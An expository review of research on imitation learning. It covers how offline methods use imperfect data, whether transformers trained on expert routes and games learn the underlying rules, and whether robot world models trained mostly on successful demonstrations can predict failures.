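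Results elsewhere were less clear. In a large maze, cloning the expert succeeded 4.8% of the time and tuned CQL never did. On a door-opening task with human demonstrations, cloning did slightly better. Without careful tuning, CQL was generally no better than cloning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that if a sophisticated offline method can't beat cloning, either the dataset holds too little information for improvement or the method is overfitting its value estimates.

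Noisy data helps only if it includes rewards, because they show which of the random actions turned out well. Rewards also allow *stitching*, which joins the good opening of one failed journey to the good ending of another. A simpler approach is to clone only the highest-scoring journeys, but this throws away the good parts of the failures. Kumar and colleagues find that the error bound for this approach still grows as H.

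### Using weaker data without rewards

Datasets often have no recorded rewards and consist of a small set of expert demonstrations and a large amount of other material. Cloning all of it together is risky. If a clone of the 90/10 dataset samples actions in proportion to the data, it picks a wrong action 8% of the time and completes 100 steps without a mistake in about one of every 4,200 journeys.

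Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, prove that pooling can do damage that persists however much data there is. In the worst case, the clone scores below the expert by about (1 − η) times the gap between the expert's score and the other demonstrator's, where η is the expert's share of the data. If half the data come from someone who scores half as much as the expert, that worst case leaves the clone about a quarter below the expert's score.

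Their remedy, ISW-BC, weights each record using a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's records from the pooled ones. The classifier gives the record a score c between 0 and 1, and the weight is c/(1 − c). For an ideal classifier, this equals the frequency of that state and action in the expert's data divided by their frequency in the pooled data. Cloning with these weights approximates cloning a larger set of expert data, but the classifier has to generalise. If it treats each state-action pair as unrelated to the others, any pair missing from the expert's few demonstrations gets a weight of zero, and the result is identical to plain cloning.

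Li and colleagues tested this on four simulated running robots, with one expert journey for each. They scored random behaviour as 0% and the expert as 100%. Cloning the single expert journey scored 38% on average. When the extra data came from an agent that had quickly become nearly expert, naive pooling reached 92% and the weighted method, ISW-BC, reached 94%. In another test, the extra data were ten clean expert journeys and five whose action labels had been replaced at random. Naive pooling then averaged 35% and ISW-BC 69%. The false labels contained no information about what actions do, so ISW-BC gained by ignoring the bad records rather than learning from them.

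Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, object that a method that keeps only what resembles the expert throws out the records that show how to get back after leaving the expert's path. Their method, ILID, copies an action if it leads to a state that the expert also visits, even if the expert never did anything like it. In the corridor, if a beginner facing the lava turns left, ILID would keep that turn because it leaves the beginner on a stone tile facing the door. ISW-BC would probably discard it. ILID did better than existing methods on 20 of 21 benchmarks, typically by a factor of two to five.

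A more ambitious approach learns what actions do from the weaker data and what to aim for from the expert's. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) presents MILO, which trains several neural networks on the weaker data to predict the next state. MILO then uses these predictions as a simulator, where it trains a policy to match the expert's states and actions and penalises it wherever the networks disagree. Disagreement suggests poor coverage, so the penalty is again a form of pessimism, but it doesn't need rewards. The theory only requires that the weaker data cover the expert's path.

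On five simulated robots, MILO had a million steps from mediocre policies and a very small number of expert examples. It came close to the expert on three of the robots and beat cloning on all five. Chang and colleagues then made the weaker data worse. The scores are fractions of the expert's:

| Robot | Original weaker data | Policy about half as good | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
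| Walker | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Random data contain many different actions but still give the worst results, or tie for worst, for every robot. This is probably because random actions almost never produce a run, so the data show robots flailing near their starting position rather than misstepping at full speed. This is another form of the 0.02³ problem. A dataset needs behaviour competent enough to reach the relevant states, and it also needs mistakes made in those states. However, the experiment measures coverage only through the quality of the policy, so it cannot separate coverage from policy quality.

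### Binary labels and a robot's spare data

*Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) gives every step in an expert demonstration a reward of 1 and every other step a reward of 0. If each step of delay again multiplies a reward by γ, following the expert indefinitely is worth 1/(1 − γ), and a position d steps away from the expert's states is worth γ^d/(1 − γ). A policy that maximises this value takes the shortest route it can find in the data back to the expert's states and then does what the expert does, without anyone having to define mistakes or demonstrate how to correct them.

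This works only if paths in the data meet, and two recordings of a robot arm hardly ever pass through exactly the same position. The value estimate can also favour only actions that the policy proposes, and a policy fitted tightly to sparse data proposes very few. The paper's method, RISE, deliberately blurs the differences between similar situations in two ways. It penalises policies that behave very differently in similar situations, and it copies actions between recorded moments whose camera images look alike.

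Much of the extra data was undirected play, in which a person picked up objects and moved them around without attempting the task. For fitting a table leg, it was failed or clumsy attempts. The success rates, in per cent, include ILID and a version with the same labels but no blurring:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Cloning, all data | ILID | Labels, no blurring | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
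| Lampshade (real robot) | 17.5 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 10.0 | 82.5 |
| Table leg (real robot) | 25.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Piece assembly (simulated) | 14.7 | 2.0 | 43.3 | 16.3 | 70.7 |
| Threading (simulated) | 17.3 | 0.0 | 20.3 | 9.8 | 22.7 |

Naive pooling ruined performance on three of these tasks but helped on the lampshade task, perhaps because pushing a lampshade around a table is similar to the first part of that task. Labels alone did little. RISE only slightly improved threading, which needs precision. Huang and colleagues say that users of RISE must know which parts of a task can tolerate blurring, and that good and bad data sometimes don't overlap even with RISE.

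The lampshade policy learned from 225 expert demonstrations and 276 recordings of play. No comparison run had 276 additional expert demonstrations, so the results show that play data is useful and easy to collect, but not that it is better than more demonstrations. The tests with play data also began from a wider area than the expert demonstrations covered, and a cloned policy is weakest outside the area its demonstrations cover.

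Huang and colleagues used the same recordings of a square nut for two tasks. Success rose from 18.7% to 50.7% at putting the nut on a peg, and from 18.0% to 47.9% at hanging it on a hook. This suggests that the policy learned something general from the play data. How a nut moves does not depend on where it has to go, whereas a demonstration is useful only for its own task. The robot's own attempts can also serve as extra data. When the researchers sorted these into successes and failures and retrained the lampshade policy, its success rate rose from 20% to 55% and then to 60%.

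Robotics research has continued in this direction. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, learns how promising a state is from robot attempts, human interventions and videos of people. It can learn from bodies other than the robot's because it does not estimate the value of each action in a state.

### What pessimism leaves unlearned

A pessimistic learner with only the expert's walks gives the red tiles the same low score whether they are lava or paint, so the score doesn't predict what would happen if the learner stepped on them. The learner can therefore miss the shortcut, just as the clone does. The LCB algorithm guarantees a policy nearly as good as any policy the data cover well, but this doesn't include policies that take the shortcut.

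Pessimism is also little help to a learner that has already left the expert's path, because it works by favouring familiar actions and the learner may have none to choose from. Suppose the fan has turned the walker to face the lava. The expert's walks contain no action from this position, so under the single-state rule all three moves have an average of 0, a penalty of 1 and a score of −1. If the learner breaks the tie at random, it walks into the lava one time in three.

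Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, criticise typical offline RL methods for never training the policy in out-of-distribution (OOD) states, meaning states outside the data. These methods are designed to avoid unfamiliar actions in familiar states, but the policy's behaviour in unfamiliar states is uncontrolled and can carry it further from the data. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, had earlier tried to lead the learner back to familiar states by penalising unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions.

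Mao and colleagues' method, SCAS, trains a policy to return to recorded states, preferably valuable ones. It shifts recorded states slightly with random noise, then uses a learned model to predict which actions would lead back. The resulting policies coped better with disturbances in simulation. But the corrections can only be as good as the model's predictions, and in the corridor the model would be trained on records in which nobody turns left.

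## Do models trained on expert games and routes learn the rules?

To check whether a model has learned what untried actions do, researchers need a world whose rules they know completely. Street maps and board games work well because a map lists every turn a driver can make, and a program can check any chess move, even one nobody has played. The models in these experiments mostly train by predicting the next move in recorded sequences, which is behaviour cloning. They never see the map or the rulebook, and whatever they learn about the rules from the sequences is their *implicit world model*.

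A model that has learned almost nothing about a game can still pass the obvious test of whether its next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full, and the only illegal move is to play in a full column. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

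Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer sequences. They count a model as accepting a continuation if it gives each move in it a probability above 1%. Their *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same corner with the same destination, and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. Their *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states and compares how the model's accepted continuations differ with how the possible continuations differ. Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

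### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each taxi ride as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, on three sets of rides:

1. *Shortest paths* connect the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides by the shortest route.
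2. *Noisy shortest paths* do the same after adding random traffic delays to every street, with 50 different traffic patterns.
3. *Random walks* start at a random intersection and take a random street at every corner. The destination is wherever the walk ends.

The shortest-path model looks like an excellent navigator. For new pairs of origin and destination, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination within the length limit. These are the results, in per cent:

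| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction, precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
| Distinction, recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Valid routes, 50% detours | 0 | 0 | 97 |
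| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The first row is rounded, and no model was perfect. The pattern was the same when the researchers forced the legal turn that the model ranked lowest instead of a random one. At a 10% rate of forced turns, valid routes fell to 6% and 4% for the two shortest-path models and stayed at 100% for the random-walk model.

A single detour seems to be enough to make most of the shortest-path model's rides invalid. The rides in its training set average about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, a ride of that length has no detours with probability 0.99³⁸, or 68%, which is close to the 69% of routes that were valid. The model is in the same position as the clone in the corridor with the fan, because no shortest path contains a wrong turn and its correction.

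### Is it the data, or the amount of data?

The three models differ in size and amount of training data as well as in their routes. The training sets contain 2.9 million, 31 million and 91 million sequences. The shortest-path model has 89 million parameters and the other two have 1.5 billion. The random-walk model might therefore be better simply because it is bigger and was trained on more examples.

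The noisy-path run addresses much of this objection. It used the same large network as the random-walk run and ten times as many sequences as the shortest-path run. It made five passes through its data, compared with one for the random-walk run, so it processed about 8.4 billion tokens (mostly directions) rather than 4.7 billion. Yet it did no better than the shortest-path model at compression and slightly worse with random detours. A 17-fold increase in model size and far more data brought almost no benefit while the routes stayed close to optimal.

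*World Modeling in Transformers*, a re-examination by Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), makes size an even less likely explanation. It includes a narrower random-walk model that has, by the usual formula for such networks, about as many parameters as the shortest-path model. In a test that forced the least likely legal turn three times out of four, the narrower model completed 77.5% of rides and the shortest-path model completed none.

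The random-walk set has three times as many sequences as the noisy-path set, and its walks start evenly across the map, while real taxi rides cluster in busy areas. Vafa and colleagues did not run a *matched control*, a comparison using the same amount of training data but without the factor being tested. Here that would mean comparing 2.9 million random walks with the 2.9 million shortest paths. Calling the amount of data a minor factor would be too strong, but the noisy-path result makes it hard to believe that quantity explains a gap between 3% and 100%.

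Beckmann and colleagues could also reliably read the taxi's current position from the large random-walk model's internal activity for 99.6% of intersections, compared with 12.7% for the shortest-path model and 17.1% for the noisy-path model. These figures depend on the method, since Vafa and colleagues had trained a separate classifier that read the shortest-path model's position correctly 91% of the time. All three models, however, encoded the direction to the destination, and the random-walk model did so only slightly more accurately than the others. A model may need only this direction and information about common routes to predict shortest paths.

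On trips of 10 to 25 blocks, the random-walk model's successful routes were on average 3.7 times as long as necessary, because it imitates walks that wander. Beckmann and colleagues found a direction in its internal activity that controls this wandering. Adjusting it cut the ratio to 1.26, but the share of rides ending at the destination fell from 94.7% to 88.6%. The model had learned where the streets go from the random walks, and it could use much of that knowledge to find shorter routes, which its training data did not demonstrate how to do.

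Even a model trained on random walks fails the compression test for half of all states, and the map that Vafa and colleagues drew from its routes has streets that run in impossible directions. Beckmann and colleagues attribute these failures to the model losing track of its position on a map it has learned well. The problem is worst when a ride has already lasted 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 away. Ordinary random walks rarely get far from where they started, so such situations make up only 0.1% of their states. They make up 5.4% of states in the researchers' harder test, where they account for 57% of the rides that leave the map.

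Changing the training objective is another option, but it can introduce new errors. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a tiny model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training it to predict two steps ahead instead of one also strengthened a link from A to D, which appears in neither path, because C and D both lead to E. To fix this, they also trained the model's predictions to match its own later internal states, and they report that this makes routes on the Manhattan data more robust to disturbances.

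### Othello

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained one model on championship games and another on synthetic games made of random legal moves. Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on both. The championship model scored 0% on compression and 27% on distinction recall, compared with 98% and 100% for the synthetic model. With 10% random detours, the championship model completed 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the synthetic model.

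This looks like the taxi result, but it is weaker evidence. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the championship set has 132,588 games and the synthetic set has 23,796,010, about 180 times as many. The taxi experiments included an intermediate run on noisy paths, but there is no equivalent here, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of expert play from that of a small dataset. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained new models on 20 million generated games and again got nearly perfect predictions of the legal moves. This confirms that a large number of random games is enough, but it does not show that an equally large number of expert games would fail.

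### Chess models that look sound

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) make a fairer comparison in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained chess models of the same size on random games and on *curated* games, meaning games played by people or strong chess programs. The largest sets were 10 million random games, 8 million games by the chess program Stockfish and 16 million human games from Lichess. With ordinary next-move training, all three models chose legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in new games of the kind they had trained on.

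The researchers then had an opponent play White against each model, starting from 1,000 openings taken from the model's training data. The opponent plays only legal moves, and it wins if the model replies with an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. The strongest opponent looks one move ahead and picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. It beat the random-game model in 97% of games and the Lichess model in about 38.5%, the reverse of what the taxi and Othello results would suggest.

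Part of the gap arises because the test counts both illegal moves and false endings as failures. Against the random-game model, the strongest opponent forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. On illegal moves alone, the random-game model is not much worse than the Lichess model. The study also includes two sets of 500,000 games, one random and one of high-quality play. Models trained on either set chose legal moves about 96% of the time in ordinary games, but failed in nearly every game against the strongest opponent. With so little data, the type of game made little difference to either result.

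The Lichess model's advantage shrank when the openings changed. Balogh and Jelasity replaced the familiar openings with random legal moves and repeated the test. These are the model's failure rates, in per cent, against three opponents:

| White's moves | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen to provoke illegal replies | about 38.5 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 86.4 |
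| Random legal moves | 10.7 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 49.5 |
| The model's own favourite legal moves | 28.7 | 20.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 |

Balogh and Jelasity's explanation is that models trained on good games tend towards familiar play. Such a model predicts moves that are good as well as legal, so it concentrates on a few of them. On average, the Lichess model's uncertainty about each token is roughly equivalent to a choice between two equally likely options, compared with six for the random-game model. The model being tested also makes half the moves, so from a familiar opening, its own choices help keep the game in the kind of position it has seen many times, and the test doesn't expose the gaps in its knowledge of the rules.

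The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and the failures after random openings show only that unfamiliar positions cause mistakes. The bottom row of the table is better evidence for a pull towards familiar play. When both sides play the model's preferred moves, even 40 random moves at the start do not make failure more likely. The model fails much more often when an opponent keeps pushing it away from normal play.

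General-purpose language models also make more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested them on boards with randomly placed pieces. The player to move was in check in 54% of these positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, and most illegal moves failed to deal with the check. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions with a check. In random positions without one, the lowest rate for any model was 0.9%. Even without a check, the older GPT-4o's rate rose from 32.7% in nearly familiar positions to 51.7% in random ones. Unfamiliarity therefore matters by itself, but some of the increase in illegal moves comes from the rule that a player must get out of check, which rarely applies in familiar positions.

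### Illegal moves and bad moves

Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves. Experts only ever play three of them, and the other 27 are blunders. The blunders never appear in the experts' games, and neither do illegal moves such as moving a bishop sideways. A model that fits those games perfectly gives both kinds of move a probability of zero, so it cannot distinguish blunders from illegal moves, just as the walker could not distinguish lava from a wall.

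Random play helps a model tell bad legal moves from illegal ones, because each legal move comes up about one time in 30 and an illegal move never does. After 200 visits to the position, the chance that a particular legal move has not appeared is about 0.1%. Most chess positions never recur that often, so in practice a model has to generalise from similar ones. Human games also include some bad legal moves, because people blunder, so they obscure the difference less completely than this example suggests.

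The same ambiguity affects the compression and distinction scores. If a model gives a terrible but legal Othello move a probability of 0.5%, the move falls below the 1% threshold and the test treats it as impossible under the model. Some of the championship model's poor score may therefore come from correctly giving bad moves a low probability. The detour test is fairer here because it requires only that the model's own choice be legal.

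Balogh and Jelasity tried to remove the ambiguity by training some models on the full set of legal moves. For each position in a game, a program that applies the rules lists every piece that can move and every square it can reach, and the model learns to give them equal probability. The games are the same, but the training target also includes the legal moves that the players did not choose.

On the Lichess data, this reduced illegal moves in ordinary test games from about 15 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The model also correctly recognised when a game had ended by checkmate or stalemate in 61% of test games, up from 31%. Against an opponent playing random moves, the average game lasted 132 moves after the opening, up from 50, which Balogh and Jelasity take as a sign of greater resilience.

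The longer games are hard to interpret, though. The ordinary Lichess model failed in only 10.7% of its games against the random opponent, so most of those games must have ended early for legitimate reasons, such as checkmate. A model that gives all legal moves equal probability doesn't favour winning moves, so its games last longer, and it failed in 91.4% of them. Illegal moves ended 15% of its games, compared with 5% for the ordinary model. Many of these models break down suddenly after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, so they evidently hadn't learned rules that apply at any length. Listing the legal moves improved the model's play in ordinary games but did not make it reliable elsewhere.

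Knowing which moves are legal is also different from knowing how they change the board. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) used the moves of 10 million human games to train models to report the complete position after every move, including details such as castling rights. They then tested the models on random legal games, counting a prediction as correct only if every detail was right. The largest models scored at least 99.95% on human games and between 96.6% and 99.0% on random games of the same length.

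A model can learn most of what moves do from human games, even in positions that people would never reach, if the training data include the result of each move. It helps that every move in the random test also appears somewhere in the human games, and only the combinations are new. On full-length random games, which run longer than human ones, the best model scored about 80%, and one that had scored 98.7% on the shorter random games dropped to 61.2%. Walker and Lyons did not train any models on random games, so it is unclear how much of this shortfall comes from human habits in the training data and how much from the difficulty of tracking a long game.

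## Can robot world models trained on successes predict failures?

Walker and Lyons trained their chess models on the board position that followed each move. In robotics, the equivalent is an *action-conditioned world model*, which takes a camera image and a list of commands for a robot's arm and gripper, and predicts the resulting video. It learns p(I₁, …, I_H | I₀, a₀, …, a_(H−1)), where I₀ is the current image, each a is a command and H is the number of frames to predict. Engineers can use such a model to test a policy without a robot, or let the policy practise inside it. The model must then predict the results of bad actions correctly too, because an imperfect policy will try many of them.

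Most robot recordings are successful demonstrations, since operators tend to keep a recording only if the task worked. *WALL-SS* (X Square Robot Team, 2026) describes an error this can cause, called a "magnet-like grasp". If the gripper almost always lifts the object after closing in these recordings, a world model can learn that closing the gripper attaches the object. Given commands that close the gripper beside a cup, with a visible gap between them, the model may generate a video in which the cup slides across the gap and rises with the gripper.

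The record of successes fits both the rule that objects rise when the gripper closes and the rule that they rise only when it closes around them. But a gap between the gripper and an object is visible on camera, and anyone who knows a little physics would pick the second rule. A model trained on a lot of other video might too, so experiments are needed to find out.

### Spoiling a good grasp

In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) took successful grasps in a simulator and altered them by shifting the hand, rotating it, or closing the gripper at the wrong time. Their dataset, Reforge, has 62,125 simulated trajectories with 96 objects, and the simulator recorded where every object went and what touched it. Many of the altered grasps still worked, and only 13,577 trajectories count as failure-related. The researchers oversampled these so that they made up 45% of the training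 segments.

In the test, a model receives one image and 16 steps of commands, and predicts the next 16 frames, about a second of video. Tracking software follows points on the object and the gripper through the predicted video. The error is their average distance, in pixels, from where the simulator put them. As a baseline, the researchers used a "prediction" that repeats the first image. They tested five pretrained models from three families, and then trained each on Reforge with their full method, WorldReforge:

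| | Object error, before | Object error, after | Gripper error, before | Gripper error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still image | 9.38 | – | 9.47 | – |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 11.62 | 9.54 | 7.61 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 7.12 | 9.63 | 2.25 |
| Cosmos3 Edge | 8.40 | 7.52 | 7.42 | 3.05 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 9.07 | 6.51 | 5.87 | 2.12 |
| Cosmos3 Super | 8.63 | 7.06 | 6.32 | 2.59 |

Before training, the best model predicted object motion only 10.4% better than the still image, and two models did worse than the still image. Zhao and colleagues blame the shortage of failures in robot data. This is probably part of the explanation, but judging from the numbers, there seem to be others.

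The two models that did worse than the still image also failed to predict the gripper's motion, which depends directly on the commands, so the commands probably had no effect on their predictions. In DreamDojo, the weights that carry this robot's commands start at zero and change only during the training on Reforge. Cosmos3 Nano is a better test because its predictions clearly followed the commands. It predicted roughly where the gripper would go, with an error 38% below the still image's, but very little of what the gripper would do to the object, where its error was only 3% below.

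But Cosmos3 Nano was also bad at predicting successes. Its object error was 11.79 when the robot was holding an object and 12.05 when the gripper closed but failed to grasp it. If the only problem were too many successes in its training, its error should have been much lower when the robot was holding the object. Some of the error must come from other sources, such as the unfamiliar look of the simulator.

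Training on Reforge cut Cosmos3 Nano's object error by 28.2%, and by 35.0% for objects not in the training data. Most of the overall reduction came from the data, since ordinary training on the same segments cut the error by 24.9%. The rest came from two additional training objectives. One gives more weight to the small parts of the image around objects and contacts, and the other trains the model to track points on an object's surface from frame to frame.

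Object error fell less on failure-related clips (21%) than on the others (37%). The model evidently learned a lot from the Reforge data about this simulator in general, as well as about failed grasps.

DreamDojo's gripper predictions improved, but its error on object motion rose by 21%. One possible reason is that the model had started to predict object movement but sometimes got the direction wrong, which can produce a larger error than a still image would.

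Zhao and colleagues also tested on real video, including 100 clips from a set of failures they recorded with a real arm. Cosmos3 Nano's predictions came closer to the recordings, by 0.68 decibels on those failures and 1.04 decibels on DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings. On DROID, the gain was again larger for successful attempts (1.34) than for failed ones (0.92). The decibel score measures how closely the pixels match across the whole image, so it can rise even if the model doesn't move the object correctly.

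### Equal amounts of data, different mixtures

The experiments so far cannot separate the value of failures from the value of extra practice in the simulator. Zhao and colleagues ran a matched control that does. They trained Cosmos3 Nano on four sets of 1,536 segments each, for the same number of steps. One set contained only successful holding. In the others, half the segments showed failed contact, either with the gripper at least partly closed or with it open. These are the object errors:

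| Training data | Closed-gripper failures | Open-gripper failures | Successful holding | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 12.05 | 7.98 | 11.79 | 9.07 |
| Holding only | 12.78 | 7.21 | 7.09 | 7.70 |
| Holding and closed-gripper failures | 10.48 | 6.27 | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Holding and open-gripper failures | 11.82 | 6.71 | 7.16 | 7.31 |
| Holding and both kinds | 11.22 | 6.49 | 7.59 | 7.25 |

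The model trained only on successes achieved about two-thirds of the best mixture's overall improvement. It even got better at predicting what happens when an open gripper bumps into something. This is evidence against the idea that a model must see failures to predict them. But only the last stage of training was limited to successes. Cosmos3 Nano had a great deal of earlier training, which may well have included objects sliding, tipping over and falling. Claims that a world model learned about failures from successes alone are hard to assess without knowing what was in its pretraining.

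Closed-gripper failures are the exception, because training on successes raised the model's error on them from 12.05 to 12.78. A gripper that has closed without catching the object looks much like one that has succeeded, so the shortcut of assuming that grasping means lifting should harm predictions most in these cases. Replacing half the successes with closed-gripper failures lowered the error to 10.48.

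The success-only model remained the best at predicting successful holding. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model learns from failed contact how objects respond when pushed, and from holding that a grasped object stays in the gripper. However, the differences in the holding column are small, and each model was trained with only one random seed. Oddly, closed-gripper failures also helped more with open-gripper tests than open-gripper failures did.

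### Several actions from the same starting point

A model can score well on average by predicting what usually happens in a scene, regardless of the commands. To test for this, Zhao and colleagues used 100 pairs of simulated runs that begin with the same image but continue with different commands. In one pair, a marker slips out of the gripper in one run and rises with it in the other. For each pair, they subtracted one predicted video from the other, did the same with the actual videos, and measured the squared difference between the two results.

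Using a still image as the prediction assumes that the choice of commands makes no difference, and it scored 6.06 (lower is better). The pretrained Cosmos3 Nano scored 7.35. Its predictions changed with the commands, but so inaccurately that it did worse than the still image. After WorldReforge, the model scored 4.17.

Yu and colleagues use branches of this kind as training data for OPENWAM. They took states from 500 demonstrations of ten simulated tasks, restored each state in the simulator, and ran altered commands from it. For example, some commands stop the arm, reverse it, jerk it sideways or open the gripper at the wrong time. This produced 32,000 segments. The world model receives only the current images, the position of the arm and gripper, and the commands, without the instruction or any earlier history.

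The test again starts from a single state, with 16 different continuations. The model passes if its prediction for one set of commands looks more like the video of those commands than like any of the other 15 videos. A model trained only on demonstrations passed 21.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. A model trained only on branched data passed 71.3% of the time, and its prediction error was 34.5% lower.

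The branched data contain about 30 times as many recorded commands as the demonstrations, so quantity may explain some of this gain. More demonstrations would probably have helped much less, because they would mostly repeat the same successful movements, but the study did not test this. The test branches also came from the same procedure as the training branches.

Demonstrations were still useful. A model trained on 60% branched data and 40% demonstrations passed the test 67.7% of the time, slightly less often than the model trained on branched data alone, but its error on ordinary demonstrations was only a quarter as large. The split between failed contact and holding in WorldReforge was similar.

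Yu and colleagues also trained models that run the other way. An *inverse dynamics model* receives the current image and a video of the desired future, and works out commands that would produce it. The researchers froze several of these models and paired them with video predictors tuned to four new tasks. These are the average success rates:

| Inputs to the inverse model | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and branches |
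|---|---|---|
| Current state and desired video | 21.5% | 84.0% |
| The same, plus the instruction and earlier history | 44.5% | 47.0% |

The same data improved one model by 62 points and the other by less than three. A model that sees the instruction can choose commands that usually go with it, and may never have to learn how commands produce motion. That would explain why the model that sees the instruction did better with demonstrations alone and gained so little from the branches. On a bowl-stacking task, the branches lowered its success rate from 88% to 54%. Adding bad actions to the data may not teach a model their consequences if it has an easier way to fit the data.

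Nobody can restore a real robot's surroundings exactly, so *WALL-SS* approximates this with a procedure called rollback and replay. When a policy makes an error, an operator returns the robot to roughly where it was just before, and then performs the step correctly. The dataset keeps both recordings, but *WALL-SS* treats them as approximate matches because the object may have moved in the meantime. Each pair contains a failure, its result and an example of the right action, so it can also teach a policy what to do in states that only an imperfect policy reaches.

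### The same failures for a clone and a world model

A failed attempt is a bad example to copy, but it still records what its actions caused. In *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) added the same failures to the training data of a behaviour clone and a world model. The task, PushT, is to push a T-shaped block into a target position in simulation. The failures were 8,000 trajectories in which noisy actions left the block outside the target position.

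Training with the world model, which the paper calls world-model-based reinforcement learning, works as follows:

1. Train a world model on recorded attempts, good and bad.
2. Start with a cloned policy and let it act inside the world model.
3. At each step, compare the predicted scene with the scene at the same moment in a recorded demonstration. The closer they are, the higher the reward.
4. Adjust the policy to increase the reward, and repeat from step 2.

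The failures enter only at step 1. They help the model predict where a clumsy push will send the block, while the demonstrations still define where it should go. These are the success rates over 750 test episodes, in per cent:

| | Without extra failures | With 8,000 extra failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 15.1 | 13.6 |
| World-model training, best of 15 runs | 20.5 | 22.5 |
| World-model training, average of 15 runs | 17.3 | 18.5 |

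The effects are in the expected directions but small. With 750 episodes, chance alone could produce a drop of 1.5 points. The rise from 20.5 to 22.5 partly reflects luck, because it compares the best runs, which the researchers selected using the same episodes that provide the scores. The averages, a fairer comparison, rose by 1.2 points, with a spread between runs of about two. The harm to cloning is easier to believe because a larger drop has been found elsewhere. On Huang and colleagues' table-leg task, pooling failed attempts with expert demonstrations cut cloning's success rate from 25% to zero.

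Zhang and colleagues also have direct evidence that training on more failures made the world model less likely to predict false successes. They added drifting noise to the actions in successful PushT trajectories and replayed them in both the simulator and the world model. With moderate noise, the world model predicted many more successes than occurred in the simulator. Training on additional noisy data narrowed the gap. The original dataset already had 500 failed episodes per task alongside 1,000 successes, so a moderate number of failures had not been enough to prevent these errors.

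A policy that practises inside such a model can learn to exploit these errors. The researchers limited how far the policy could move from the clone, and when the limit was well chosen, the policy consistently improved on the clone. The limit works like pessimism because it keeps the policy near actions that the data cover.

### Learning from near misses

Even a model trained on many failures may not distinguish well between a good grasp and one that just misses. Videos of the two are nearly identical until the lift, and an objective that averages prediction error over the whole scene gives little weight to a small gap beside a finger. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a separate training stage.

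The first stage trains a world model on successes and failures together. The failures come from deliberate disturbances in the simulator and from half-trained policies, whose mistakes tend to be subtler. The second stage pairs each successful segment with the most similar-looking failure from about the same point in the same task. It adds a loss of max(0, 0.7 − d), where d is the distance between the model's internal predictions for the two futures. This pushes the predictions apart until d reaches 0.7. In the third stage, a robot policy trains on expert demonstrations, with an added penalty when the world model predicts that the policy's actions will lead away from a successful outcome. After training, the robot runs without the world model.

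These are the policy's success rates, in per cent, on three sets of simulated tasks:

| World model used in training | RoboTwin, standard | RoboTwin, randomised scenes | LIBERO | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 68.8 | 60.2 |
| Trained on successes | 82.4 | 81.9 | 97.5 | 69.6 | 63.0 |
| Trained on successes and failures | 83.0 | 83.5 | 97.8 | 70.7 | 63.4 |
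| The same, plus matched pairs | 85.7 | 86.1 | 98.4 | 72.0 | 64.8 |

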